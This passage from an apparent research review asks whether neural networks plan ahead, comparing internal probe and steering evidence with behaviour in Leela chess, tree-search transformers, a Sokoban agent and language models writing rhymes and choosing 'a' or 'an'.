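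We would expect this result whether Leela compared the two lines or assessed each separately. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so making one of two favoured moves less attractive raises the probability of the other. The experiment does show that later moves in both lines affect the choice. The groups were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each.

### Do Leela's solve rates fall with depth?

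If the internal measurements reflect a limit on Leela's look-ahead, it should choose the right first move less often when the reason for that move lies seven moves ahead than when it lies three ahead. When depth and general difficulty are the same, Leela should also do worse on first moves that work because of a later recapture than on those that work because of a sacrifice.

Existing studies come close to this test but don't carry it out. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tested Leela's policy network on 10,000 Lichess puzzles and found that it solved fewer of those with higher difficulty ratings. But these ratings depend on how often people fail, and a short puzzle with a surprising move can be harder for people than a long series of obvious checks. The study also counted a puzzle as solved only if all of Leela's moves were right or it reached checkmate,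 so longer solutions gave it more chances to fail.

Their comparison of layers is more useful. They converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move, as if the network ended there, and had the resulting players compete. Playing strength was 1117 Elo after layer 11, 1356 after layer 12 and 2268 at the final output. Success on difficult puzzles also rose fastest in the last few layers. This timing fits the internal evidence, because information about the third move reaches the first move's square around layer 12. But other abilities probably improve in these layers too, and activations from earlier layers may be in a form the output stage cannot use well.

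Leela also makes mistakes that depth does not explain. Cruz constructed some simple positions with two different ways to force checkmate in three moves, counting both sides' moves, and Leela did not always choose either. Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles, some just as short, that Leela solved in its middle layers but then played wrongly. A wrong answer to a shallow problem therefore doesn't show that the network failed to look far enough ahead.

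A better test would use all the available puzzles, including those Leela fails to solve, and grade each with the same search program. Researchers would compare first-move accuracy at different depths among puzzles with similar patterns and difficulty ratings. A drop in accuracy between five and seven moves, especially in the patterns where Cruz found weak internal effects, would be good evidence that the internal measure reflects a limit on Leela's play.

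### When the mechanism has a known limit

Nobody knows Leela's algorithm well enough to calculate its maximum depth. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a much simpler case where this is possible. They trained a six-layer transformer to find paths through trees, which are branching diagrams with exactly one route from the root to any other point. Each tree had 16 points, and the input listed its connections in shuffled order. The network had to write out the path from the root to a given endpoint, one point at a time. To choose the first step correctly, it had to work out which branch led to the endpoint.

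It does this by working backwards. The first layer joins the two ends of each connection, so that every point's position in the input also contains the point above it. The second layer starts at the goal and finds the point above it, the third finds the next point up, and so on. If the network has L layers, this procedure can climb at most

d = L − 1

connections in a forward pass. With six layers, the limit is five. The researchers checked the account by replacing each attention head's output with its output on another tree, where the account predicted that it should be the same. For paths within the limit, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

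Yet the network produced the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees, including trees with longer paths. Anyone who measured its look-ahead depth by its success rate would have missed the limit of five.

Two other mechanisms make up for the limit. While the network climbs from the goal, it also climbs from other points in the tree and stores these partial paths in parts of the input it no longer needs. If one climb finds the route from B to the goal and another finds the route from A to B, the network can join them into a route from A to the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored paths with those from another tree. This made no difference when the goal was up to four connections away, very little at five, and a large difference beyond that. The limit therefore appears in the internal evidence exactly where it was calculated to be, although performance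 hardly changes there.

The other mechanism is a heuristic that favours a next point with further branches over one where the path ends. It works well on long paths because a tree with only 16 points has few left over for side branches, and many of those end immediately. The heuristic should work much less well on larger trees with long side branches, so these would be a better behavioural test of the backward procedure, provided that the network could handle the larger input.

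In other small transformers the limit does appear in behaviour. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes networks that decide whether two points in a diagram are connected. The theory predicts that a network with L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L, because each layer can join stretches found by the previous layer. Two-layer networks were more than 99% accurate below 9 steps and three-layer networks below 27, and both were unreliable above those distances. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), accuracy declined more gradually. A three-layer network solved every three-step problem, 46.1% of four-step problems and 25.1% of five-step problems. That paper's theory predicted that the network would solve four-step problems only when the facts came in certain orders.

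We therefore cannot infer how far ahead a network looks from its number of layers without knowing the algorithm it uses. Six layers allow five steps if each layer climbs a single connection, but 729 if each one triples the distance covered. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes another construction, where each added layer doubles the distance once the network is deep enough. The network also has to learn the algorithm during training. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), transformers that failed to discover a multi-step strategy memorised their training examples and did no better than chance on new ones, so a limit in behaviour may reflect what a network failed to learn. Looking seven moves ahead is thus compatible with Leela's fifteen layers, but cannot be predicted from them.

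### Fifty steps in Sokoban

The internal measure of depth seems much larger in the Sokoban agent, where the box probe of Taufeeque and colleagues reached 50 steps ahead. But a step in Sokoban is not comparable with a move in chess. Fifty steps may consist of a few walks and straight pushes, with no opponent, whereas a chess player often has around 30 legal moves each turn.

The 50-step figure measures how early a probe can read a move, whether or not the moves before it are already in the plan, so it also differs from the length of route the agent can plan. Routes grow from both ends, so the last pushes onto a target may be readable while there is still a gap in the middle. The network could then represent a move 50 steps away without having a complete route to it.

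The zigzag levels test whether the network can connect the whole route. The agent has to move boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right, through vertical lanes. Each level offers few real choices, so the difficulty comes mainly from the length of the route. The largest level the agent solved, 15 by 15 squares, has five lanes. On larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find a way through the rest.

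The two measures may agree better than they first appear to. Five lanes of about 13 squares make a route of roughly 60 squares, which is not far beyond 50 steps. The probe still works well at that distance, and the long-term memory channels extend that far too. The comparison is rough because the route's exact length depends on the layout and the probe's reach was measured on ordinary levels, whose time limit would hide a much longer reach.

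More thinking steps do not get the agent past 15 by 15 squares, but stronger memory weights do. How far ahead it can plan therefore seems to depend more on how well it keeps a plan in memory than on how long it can think.

A network can also commit to a bad route as far in advance as to a good one, so looking far ahead doesn't guarantee a good plan. A probe on Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy, but the ResNet solved far fewer medium levels than the DRC.

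## Do networks form a new plan when something is changed midway?

A network can recover from a disturbance without forming a new plan. A heuristic policy, which doesn't plan at all, responds to the changed situation as it would to any other, and this is often enough for it to recover.

*Going with the Flow* (2026) compares a robot controller that generates a whole movement in advance with learned policies that react to each new observation. When something changes during a task, the first controller's prediction error jumps, which triggers a new movement. The reactive policies kept running on the updated observations and succeeded less often. The paper attributes this to their having to learn recovery from examples that may not resemble the situation after a disturbance. Reactive policies can still work when the examples do cover that situation.

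Behavioural tests of language-model agents can also fail to distinguish forming a new plan from following a simple rule. *MAP* (2026) moves an object that the agent needs and measures how often the agent still succeeds, how often it looks in at least one other place, and how many more steps it takes before it succeeds or runs out of time. An agent could do well on all of these measures by following the rule "If the object isn't here, look somewhere else".

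### What would distinguish replanning from reaction?

Better evidence would come from decoding the network's plan during the disturbance. If a wall appears ten squares ahead on a box's route and the network replans, the decoded plan for that part of the route should change while the agent is still carrying out the part that the wall doesn't affect. Since a probe can predict moves that the network has not planned, researchers should also try keeping the old plan fixed in the network's activations. If the network acts on that plan, the agent should then head for the blocked route.

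The new route should also involve more than going round a single obstacle, which an agent can do by following a local rule. Such a rule is much less likely to produce a route that first moves a box away from its target and then brings it back from the other side.

Longer detours should also take more computation. The DRC's results on the corridor levels fitted a planning speed of about four squares per step. If it replans at a similar speed, a detour of 8 squares should take about two steps to form and one of 16 squares about four, plus the time to clear the old route. A reactive policy would respond at the next move in both cases. If the wall appears three steps before a push that the agent cannot undo, the agent should usually manage the shorter detour and often fail on the longer one. Long detours are harder in other ways too, so the experiment would need a comparison with agents that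 have ample time to plan after the wall appears.

### Detours and devaluation in animals

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone could read a plan from a network. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik trained rats in a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths joined before reaching the food. When a block closed the short path before the junction, the rats usually took the medium path. When the block was beyond the junction, it closed both paths, and most rats took the long path without trying the medium one.

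This result counts against a fixed ranking of habits, which would have sent the rats to the medium path in both cases. Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results, but its design could be adapted to Sokoban by adding a wall that closes both the best route and the next best. The DRC's plan might include the second route at first, but the agent should not start pushing a box along it.

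However, the test is weaker for a network than for a rat. Tolman and Honzik's rats knew one maze, whereas the Sokoban agents trained on hundreds of thousands of levels. For such an agent, a board with an extra wall may be no different from any other board, and a good enough heuristic policy could find the detour without replanning.

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts because of what an action leads to. In a 1981 version, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unattractive by pairing it, away from the lever, with a drug that causes nausea. The rats pressed less when they returned to the lever. It no longer delivered food, so they could not have learned from these new presses that the food was now unpleasant.

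If the rats had been acting only from a habit strengthened by past rewards, they would have kept pressing the lever as before, as rats with much longer training often do. They must have combined their knowledge that pressing the lever produced food with the food's new value. But this requires linking only one action to its outcome, so it does not show that an animal can work out a sequence of actions.

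The trained DRC's weights are fixed, so it cannot learn that a target has lost its value. The closest equivalent would be to move or remove a target midway and see whether the agent abandons its route there. Bush and colleagues changed walls and Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's plans, but neither group tried this.

### When walls appear or disappear

Bush and colleagues made two kinds of change to hand-designed Sokoban levels while reading the agent's plan. In the first, they added a wall after the agent's first step, blocking an obvious route between a box and a target. In all five examples they show, the network forms a new route within the next five steps.

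Some of these routes are long detours. In one example, the agent first plans to push a box straight down to its target. After the wall appears, the new plan takes the box right, down, left and then up, so the last push goes in the opposite direction to the original ones. A simple rule for stepping round obstacles would not produce this route. The decoded plan also contains pushes that the agent has not yet made, as we would expect if it had replanned.

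The examples do not test whether longer detours take more computation. They show what happens to the plan, but not how often the agent goes on to solve the level. Because the researchers selected the examples, the result of five out of five cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

In the second kind of change, Bush and colleagues removed a wall, which opened a shorter route. The agent's plan switched to this route in three of the five examples they show. In the other two, the agent kept its old route. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives.

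These failures are in some ways better evidence of a stored plan than the successes. A memoryless policy would choose between the old route and the short cut as if the wall had never been there, so if it usually takes short cuts, it should take this one too. The DRC's plan seems somewhat resistant to change, as we would expect if adding a wall starts pruning the old route but removing a wall does not.

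The timing of the changes also fits this explanation. The network switched plans in both examples where the wall disappeared after the first step, in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, but not in the one where it disappeared after the third. Later removals gave the network more time to complete its original route. But each example used a different level, so other differences between the levels could explain the pattern.

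The contrast between blocked routes and short cuts is also statistically weak. Even treating the ten examples as a random sample, a split of five new plans against three would arise by chance about 22% of the time if both changes were equally likely to produce one. The mechanism is a better reason than these examples to expect a difference.

A larger experiment could measure the inertia directly. Let p₀ be the share of levels on which a network with a blank memory takes the short cut, starting from the board as it stands after the wall has gone. Let pₜ be the share on which the original network takes it when the wall disappears after step t. The effect of the old plan is then

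inertia = p₀ − pₜ.

This should be zero for a network without memory, such as the ResNet. For the DRC, it should rise with t until the original route is complete. The blank network should get some thinking steps first, since otherwise it might miss the short cut only because it had no time to form a plan.

### When researchers change the plan itself

Researchers can also edit the agent's plan without changing the board. The main evidence comes from Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), who found that the agent usually returned to a better route once they stopped steering it, though they give no rate.

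The researchers' example is a nearly empty level with one box. They steered the direction of the box for the first four steps, and the agent followed the steering. On the fifth step, without steering, the agent left the imposed route and took a shorter one. The agent recovered, but this doesn't show whether it replanned or only reacted to the current board. The board had changed after four steps, and a heuristic policy that had never represented the imposed route would also take the shorter one.

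It is also unclear how much of the old plan the edit removed. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the activations at the current square of the box, target or agent. The rest of the network's memory could still have contained the original plan, and the network might have returned to it when the steering stopped. They acknowledge that the contradictory information may have made the network malfunction.

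Bush and colleagues steered the agent with high success rates, but they reapplied part of the edit, the part that suppressed the short route, at every step. Their results therefore show that a sustained edit can control the agent, but leave open whether an edited plan lasts. On the level with two equal routes described earlier, steering on the first step was enough to keep the agent on one of them, which is some evidence that an edited plan can last when the alternatives are equally good. An edit may persist until the network finds a better route, but two levels are too few to establish this.

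The agent also tended to resist edits that would lead to a simple dead end, possibly because the network evaluated the edited plan and rejected it. But a rule against obviously bad pushes would have the same effect, and in 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues mentioned heuristics for avoiding dead ends as one use of negative values in the short-term channels. A better test would use edits whose bad consequences appear only several pushes later, because a simple rule should miss many of them.

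### Why the best-case score is higher

Refusals of this kind lower the measured causal effect of the plan. Suppose a box is about to move up, and the researchers try to send it down, left and right in separate runs. Two of these directions lead to a dead end, so the agent pushes the box only in the remaining one. The average success rate is 33%, even though the agent followed the plan whenever that was sensible.

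This is why Taufeeque and colleagues also used the best-case score, which requires only one of the three directions to work and so would be 100% in the example. For the real box probe, the best-case score was 82.5% and the average was 49.3%. Both are measured rates, unlike the examples of recovery. The average comes from 24,000 edits and the best-case score from 8,000 situations.

The higher score does not confirm that refusals explain the lower one, because three attempts would raise the score anyway. If each edit works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three works is

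1 − (1 − p)³.

With p = 0.493, this is about 87%, slightly more than the measured 82.5%. The same calculation for the agent probe, which averaged 7.1%, gives 19.8%, against a measured 20.7%. The best-case scores are therefore close to what we would expect if failures were unrelated to dead ends.

This calculation does not rule out the researchers' explanation, because failures are probably not independent and the best-case score also excludes successes that cause a dead end. To test the explanation, they would need to report success rates separately for edits that lead to dead ends and edits that don't. If the agent resists only bad plans, edits that don't lead to dead ends should succeed far more than 49.3% of the time. If the two rates are similar, the failures are more likely due to weak or contradictory edits.

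### Can researchers do this with language-model agents?

Language-model agents are natural subjects for repeating the changed-wall experiment, but their plans are harder to read. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grid mazes presented as text. They rotated, reflected and otherwise rearranged the mazes without changing their difficulty, and found no significant change in performance. But they made these changes between runs, so the agent never had to abandon a plan.

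The researchers also trained probes to predict the agent's next ten actions from its activations. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, their best probe predicted the first action correctly 41.5% of the time and the first five all correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% and 0.1%. The activations therefore contain some information about later moves, but the probe is too inaccurate to reliably show a new plan forming in a single run.

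Arghal and colleagues also used activation patching to change the situation inside the model, copying in activity from a run where the agent or the goal was on a different square. This changed the agent's actions only when they patched all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or at the position immediately before the action. Neither result isolates a plan that the agent could revise, because patching every layer at the grid text is close to showing the model a different grid, and patching every layer just before the action is close to copying the other run's action.

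Their probes for the maze itself could be more useful in a replanning experiment. An agent that ignores a new wall may have failed to replan, or its internal map may not contain the wall. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were optimal on its decoded map. Some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and more than one can be optimal. Still, reading the map would help to distinguish a planning failure from a mistake about the maze if the probe could locate walls more accurately.

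AI systems may soon be able to collect the missing rates for Sokoban. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without giving them Bush and colleagues' results or access to the web. The agents rediscovered an average of 75.8% of the original findings across three runs. They were better at finding what the network represents than at working out how it builds and revises plans or changing its behaviour through interventions. A replanning experiment needs all three skills, but it should be considerably easier than this open-ended task if it uses hand-designed levels and a clear measure of success.

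## Do language models that plan ahead show it in what they write?

Language models that plan ahead can show it in what they write, because the early words of a sentence may suit a later word. The clearest cases are rhymes and the choice between "a" and "an". But most of the open models that researchers have examined prepare only weakly for a rhyme, and a model can rhyme well without preparing.

The behavioural signs of planning that helped in Sokoban are of little use in language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. The model cannot pause before a hard word, and it gets more computation only by producing more text, such as the filler dots described earlier or written-out reasoning. Planning is useful because the model also cannot take a word back, so a poorly chosen beginning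 may leave no good ending. The main outward sign of planning is how well the early words fit a later one.

### Planning for a word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use two conditions to define planning that a model does not write out. The first, forward planning, requires that the model internally represents a word at least two tokens ahead, and that this representation causes it to write that word. The second, backward planning, requires that the same representation also causes it to write words that lead up to the planned one. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may meet the first condition, but probably not the second, because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

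Being able to predict a model's later words from its activations is weaker evidence of planning than either condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output far ahead, even though the task needs no planning.

Even a model that meets both conditions may have a much less detailed plan than the Sokoban agent. A rhyme word represented in the model is more like a goal than a sequence of actions, and the model works out how to reach that word only if it plans backward from it.

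A simple behavioural test is to ask a model for a sentence of a set length that ends in a given word, such as "telescope". In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), a model almost always got the length exactly right when the target was below 11 words. At 24 words, its median error was less than four words. But the prompt supplies both the ending and the length, so the model doesn't have to choose a goal, and much of its success may come from keeping count of the words left. Asking for rhymes is more informative because the model has to find the ending itself.

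### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers analysed the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the model's internal computations using units called features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and each tends to respond to a single concept.

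Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison introduced by "like" was gone, so the change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers could also make the line end in an unrelated word, such as "green", by injecting a feature for that word. In a random sample of 25 poems, this worked 70% of the time.

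In one poem, the intervention was tried at every token of the prompt and worked only at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme. The result is therefore hard to explain as a last-minute push towards a particular word.

The 70% figure measures forward planning, since it is based only on how the lines ended. The evidence for backward planning comes mainly from individual examples. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also notes that the Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

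### Hiding the first line

Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed simpler tests in *What's the Plan?* and applied them to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

Their test of backward planning needs only the model's text. The researchers have a model write the second line of a couplet, then delete the first line and the last word of the second. The same model fills in the missing word without having seen what it should rhyme with. After a first line ending in "brick", for example, one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the words before "trick" already lean towards it, the model should often produce a word in the same rhyme family even with "brick" hidden. The measure of preparation is

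gain = r − r₀,

where r is the share of filled-in words that belong to the right rhyme family, and r₀ is the average share for the other families. The gain was positive in all 23 models.

This is probably the best purely behavioural measure of planning in the rhyme studies, but its weakness is that a second line usually stays on the subject of the first. If the hidden line ended in "night", the second may be about darkness, and the model might produce "night" or "light" because of the subject alone.

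Steering reduces this problem because it changes the rhyme without changing the first line. Maar and colleagues averaged a model's activations at the end of lines in one rhyme family, subtracted the average for another family, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". With the first line hidden, steered lines also led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. Words in a rhyme family may share some meaning, so subject matter could still play a smaller part.

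Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another. The largest model they steered, with 14 billion weights, then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. They also gave the model either its original second line or the steered one, without the last word, and again steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had planned backward, the steered line should have made that rhyme easier to reach, but the model was about equally successful with both.

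Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, so the difference between the two results needs explaining. Their test can detect smaller effects. With the first line hidden, the model is unlikely to favour the right rhyme unless the remaining words suggest it, so even slight preparation is detectable. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering supplies the rhyme, and the model may find a suitable word at the last moment whether or not the line prepared for one. Their automatic search also missed some of the rhyme features. Most likely, the wording of these models' lines slightly favours the rhyme, but the models do not depend on this to rhyme.

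The circuit that Hanna and Ameisen traced in the larger Qwen3 models fits this reading. The models begin the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of it, features that signal that the line is about to end become active and direct the models' attention back to the end of the first line. The models get the rhyme sound from there and use it to choose a word.

In a small minority of couplets, the researchers found features for a specific word before the model wrote it, often where the rhyming word needed a short lead-in, such as "in the" before "night". When they boosted such features while models continued a children's story, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led naturally to the word. This looks like planning a few words ahead at most.

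### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen found better evidence of backward planning over a shorter distance. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model has to choose the article to fit the noun that follows it.

Because "a" is much more common than "an", the researchers measured recall separately for each article, as the share of cases needing that article in which the model chose it. All five Qwen3 models they studied in detail, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, had a recall above 80% for "a", but the two smallest never chose "an". Recall for "an" rose with size and passed 80% only in the largest model.

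The internal evidence changes with size in much the same way. The smallest models seldom had any active features for the planned noun when they chose between "a" and "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer of these active features when they wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an", while the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases.

To test whether these features matter, the researchers set them to zero in cases the model had got right, which lowered the probability of "an". In cases the model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which greatly raised the probability of "an". Boosting random features did not help. The same interventions had almost no effect on "a", presumably because a model can choose the more common article without information about the noun.

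The features for "accountant" push the model towards "an" mostly through intermediate features, including some for the articles themselves. When Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed, so that only the direct push remained, the effects became much weaker. A direct link between the two words, perhaps learned because they so often occur together, therefore can't explain most of the influence.

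Another of their tasks tests whether a model that can work out a later word also chooses an earlier word to fit it. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should write "is 1". The models below 14 billion weights could do the subtraction, but they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", where the verb doesn't match the number.

Two other studies support the use of articles as a small test of planning. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained probes on the activations from which a model chooses between "a" and "an". In late layers, the word after the article was among a probe's top five guesses in about 90% of cases, well above the rate for randomly chosen tokens. This shows that the activations contain information about the coming word, but not that the model uses it to choose the article. Maar and colleagues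 steered 23 models towards a different noun, such as "heart" instead of "eye", and the choice of article shifted to match in all of them. Some of these models had far fewer than 14 billion weights. The mechanism may therefore exist in models well below the size at which it can overcome a preference for "a".

### A readable rhyme may have no effect

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the planned rhyme in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from activations at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average.

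Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better in ordinary text than guessing from word frequencies, but they did far better in couplets. To test whether the line break in particular mattered, Ma and Rui compared probe accuracy there with accuracy at the next token, the first of the second line. The line break's advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In the other two model families, the advantage was clear only in the largest models.

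They then patched activations from a couplet with a different rhyme into the original run. The table gives the share of completed lines that took on the other rhyme when they patched all layers at one position:

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

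Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model makes much use of the rhyme information at the line break. The other models also hold it there, to varying degrees, but apparently retrieve it from the rhyme word when producing the rhyme. In the Gemma model, the position where patching changes the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Patching only the route through those heads changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, while replacing all the activity at the line break in the best single layer changed it in 63%. These rates are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is too large for that to matter.

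A successful patch at the last word is weak evidence of planning. It is much like changing the word in the prompt, and a model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment would respond in the same way. An effect at the line break is better evidence, because the model must have put the rhyme information there itself. But the five heads could be copying a sound for use at the end of the line. Ma and Rui measured which rhyme the model produced and did not test whether the words before it prepared for that rhyme.

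Jacopin did not find the effect at the line break in four smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Feature interventions like Anthropic's worked only at or next to the end of the prompt, where the model was about to write the rhyme. Even there, they made the new word likely in only two of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme he tested. Random features also had their largest effects at the final token. A peak at one position may therefore reflect where an intervention most affects the next word, whether or not the model was planning.

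When Jacopin intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line, the injected word was the first word in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme stayed the same, even though the intervention was clearly strong enough to change the text. Replacing all the activity at the line break, without a transcoder, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin concludes that Anthropic's finding does not extend to models this small with the tools available, but does not consider this a refutation.

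### Can a model that commits early change its plan?

Earlier in 2026, Jacopin argued in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that small transformers settle on an answer in their early layers and that no later layer reverses it. He calls this prolepsis. In Gemma 2 2B, he injected a feature for one word, then added a contradictory feature in the last three of the 26 layers. The second feature did not change the model's choice, even at twice the strength of the first.

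He found a similar pattern when Llama 3.2 1B recalled facts. He replaced the activity at the words naming the subject with activity from a prompt about a different subject. This changed 22.5% of answers when he did it in the first four of the model's 16 layers, but none of 596 answers when he did it in the last four.

The result for facts probably arises because, by the last layers, the model has already copied what it needs from the subject to the end of the prompt, so changing the activity at the subject comes too late to affect the answer. Jacopin also acknowledges that transformers may preserve any strong choice, because each layer adds to a running total and seldom cancels it. His experiments are good evidence that these models reach a decision before their final layers, but weaker evidence that anything protects that decision from revision.

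This kind of commitment also differs from a failure to replan, because it lasts for only one forward pass. The model runs all its layers again for the next token, although it can reuse stored activity from earlier positions. A model that cannot reverse a choice within a pass could therefore still change its intended rhyme halfway through a line. A failure to change the rhyme would not show that the model had no plan. The Sokoban agent sometimes kept its old route after a short cut opened, and this was evidence that it had stored a route.

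Recovery from steering is equally ambiguous evidence of planning. When Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models a line written under steering but stopped steering them, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The Sokoban agent similarly returned to a better route after researchers stopped editing its plan. But the circuit in the Qwen3 models suggests that they can recover without forming a new plan, because near the end of the second line they use information from the first line, which still contains the original rhyme.

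A better test would insert words partway through a line. Suppose Haiku has written "His hunger was" and plans to end the line with "rabbit", and researchers insert "a powerful", which suits "habit" better. If the model replans, the "habit" features should strengthen and the "rabbit" features weaken before it reaches the last word. A model that improvises might write the same line, but its preference for "habit" should appear only at the end. Both words were already candidates at the line break, so the hardest version of the test would insert words that suit neither.

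### Do plans become firmer as the model writes?

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* that a model's plan shifts at first and settles as the model writes more. In their account, text written by people is slightly unfamiliar to a model and leaves it uncertain what sequence to produce, while its own words are more familiar and reduce that uncertainty.

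Researchers asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to keep guessing the heights of random British adults. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 numbers. The researchers then used regression to predict each number from the model's activations eight tokens earlier, about three numbers back. The regression's R², the share of the variation in the numbers that it accounts for, rose over the course of the sequences to nearly 0.8 for the Llama model and close to 1 for the Qwen model.

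The rise is evidence that the output becomes more predictable, but planning is only one possible reason. The models always chose their most likely next token, which often leads to repetition, and a repeating sequence is as easy to predict as 0, 2, 4, 6. Each regression also used thousands of activations as predictors but had only 69 sequences to fit, so a high R² could partly reflect overfitting. Yan and colleagues did not test whether altering the activations changed the later numbers.

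In a second experiment, the models received 64 numbers drawn at random around a hidden average and were asked for more. Their first numbers were often too low, but later ones moved towards the hidden average. When that average was 10, for example, the Llama model's first number averaged −1.9. When it continued from its own earlier output instead, its first number averaged 9.4.

This comparison supports their account less well when all the conditions are considered. For the Llama model, the first numbers differed significantly between the two kinds of starting text in five of seven conditions. After the model's own output, they were closer to the true average in three of those five and further from it in the other two. The Qwen model showed no significant difference in any condition. The early drift and correction look like a plan being revised, but a model could produce the same pattern by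 re-estimating the average before each number.

Other work finds that models usually plan only a little way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used activations to predict up to eight tokens of a model's written reasoning and found limited planning of later steps. This agrees with Ma and Rui's result for ordinary text. Unlike most text, a couplet has an ending that is constrained from the start, so a probe's success with rhymes is weak evidence of how far ahead a model plans in ordinary prose.

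### Where the studies agree

The studies differ so much in their measures that some of their apparent conflicts are not real ones.

| Study | Models | Task | Internal measure | Behavioural measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Couplets | Features at the line break, suppressed or injected | Last word of the line, with examples of rewritten lines |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1–32 billion weights | Couplets; nouns after "a" or "an" | Steering at the end of the first line or question | Rhyme recovered with the first line hidden; choice of article |
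| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6–14 billion | Articles, verbs and couplets | Features, suppressed or boosted | Correct article; whether a steered line makes the new rhyme easier |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, 0.6–70 billion | Couplets | Probes and patching | Share of lines that take on another rhyme |
| Jacopin, on the line break | Four open models, 0.6–2.6 billion | Four-line poems | Features and patching | Probability of the injected word; rhyme of the whole line |
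| Jacopin, on early commitment | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Four-line poems; facts | Features and patching in different layers | Next word |
| Yan and colleagues | Llama 8B, Qwen 7B | Lists of numbers | Regression on activations | Bias of the first numbers |

In the rhyme studies that intervened at the end of the first line, the intervention strongly affected how the second line ended, except in some of the smallest models. Maar and colleagues found that planning tends to be stronger in larger models, as did Hanna and Ameisen. In the Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied, forward planning improved at smaller model sizes than backward planning did.

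However, size alone does not determine where a model represents its planned rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B but had little effect in the other models they tested. Ma and Rui also found that it worked well in Gemma3 27B, but saw almost no effect in a Llama model more than twice its size. They could not identify what in the Gemma model's design or training explains the difference.

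## When do the internal and the behavioural evidence disagree?

The two kinds of evidence can disagree in either direction. Leela's middle layers solve thousands of chess puzzles that its final output gets wrong, so a test of its moves alone would underestimate how well it looks ahead. Conversely, language models playing four-in-a-row sometimes write out lines of play several moves deep, but the later moves seem to have little effect on which move the models choose.

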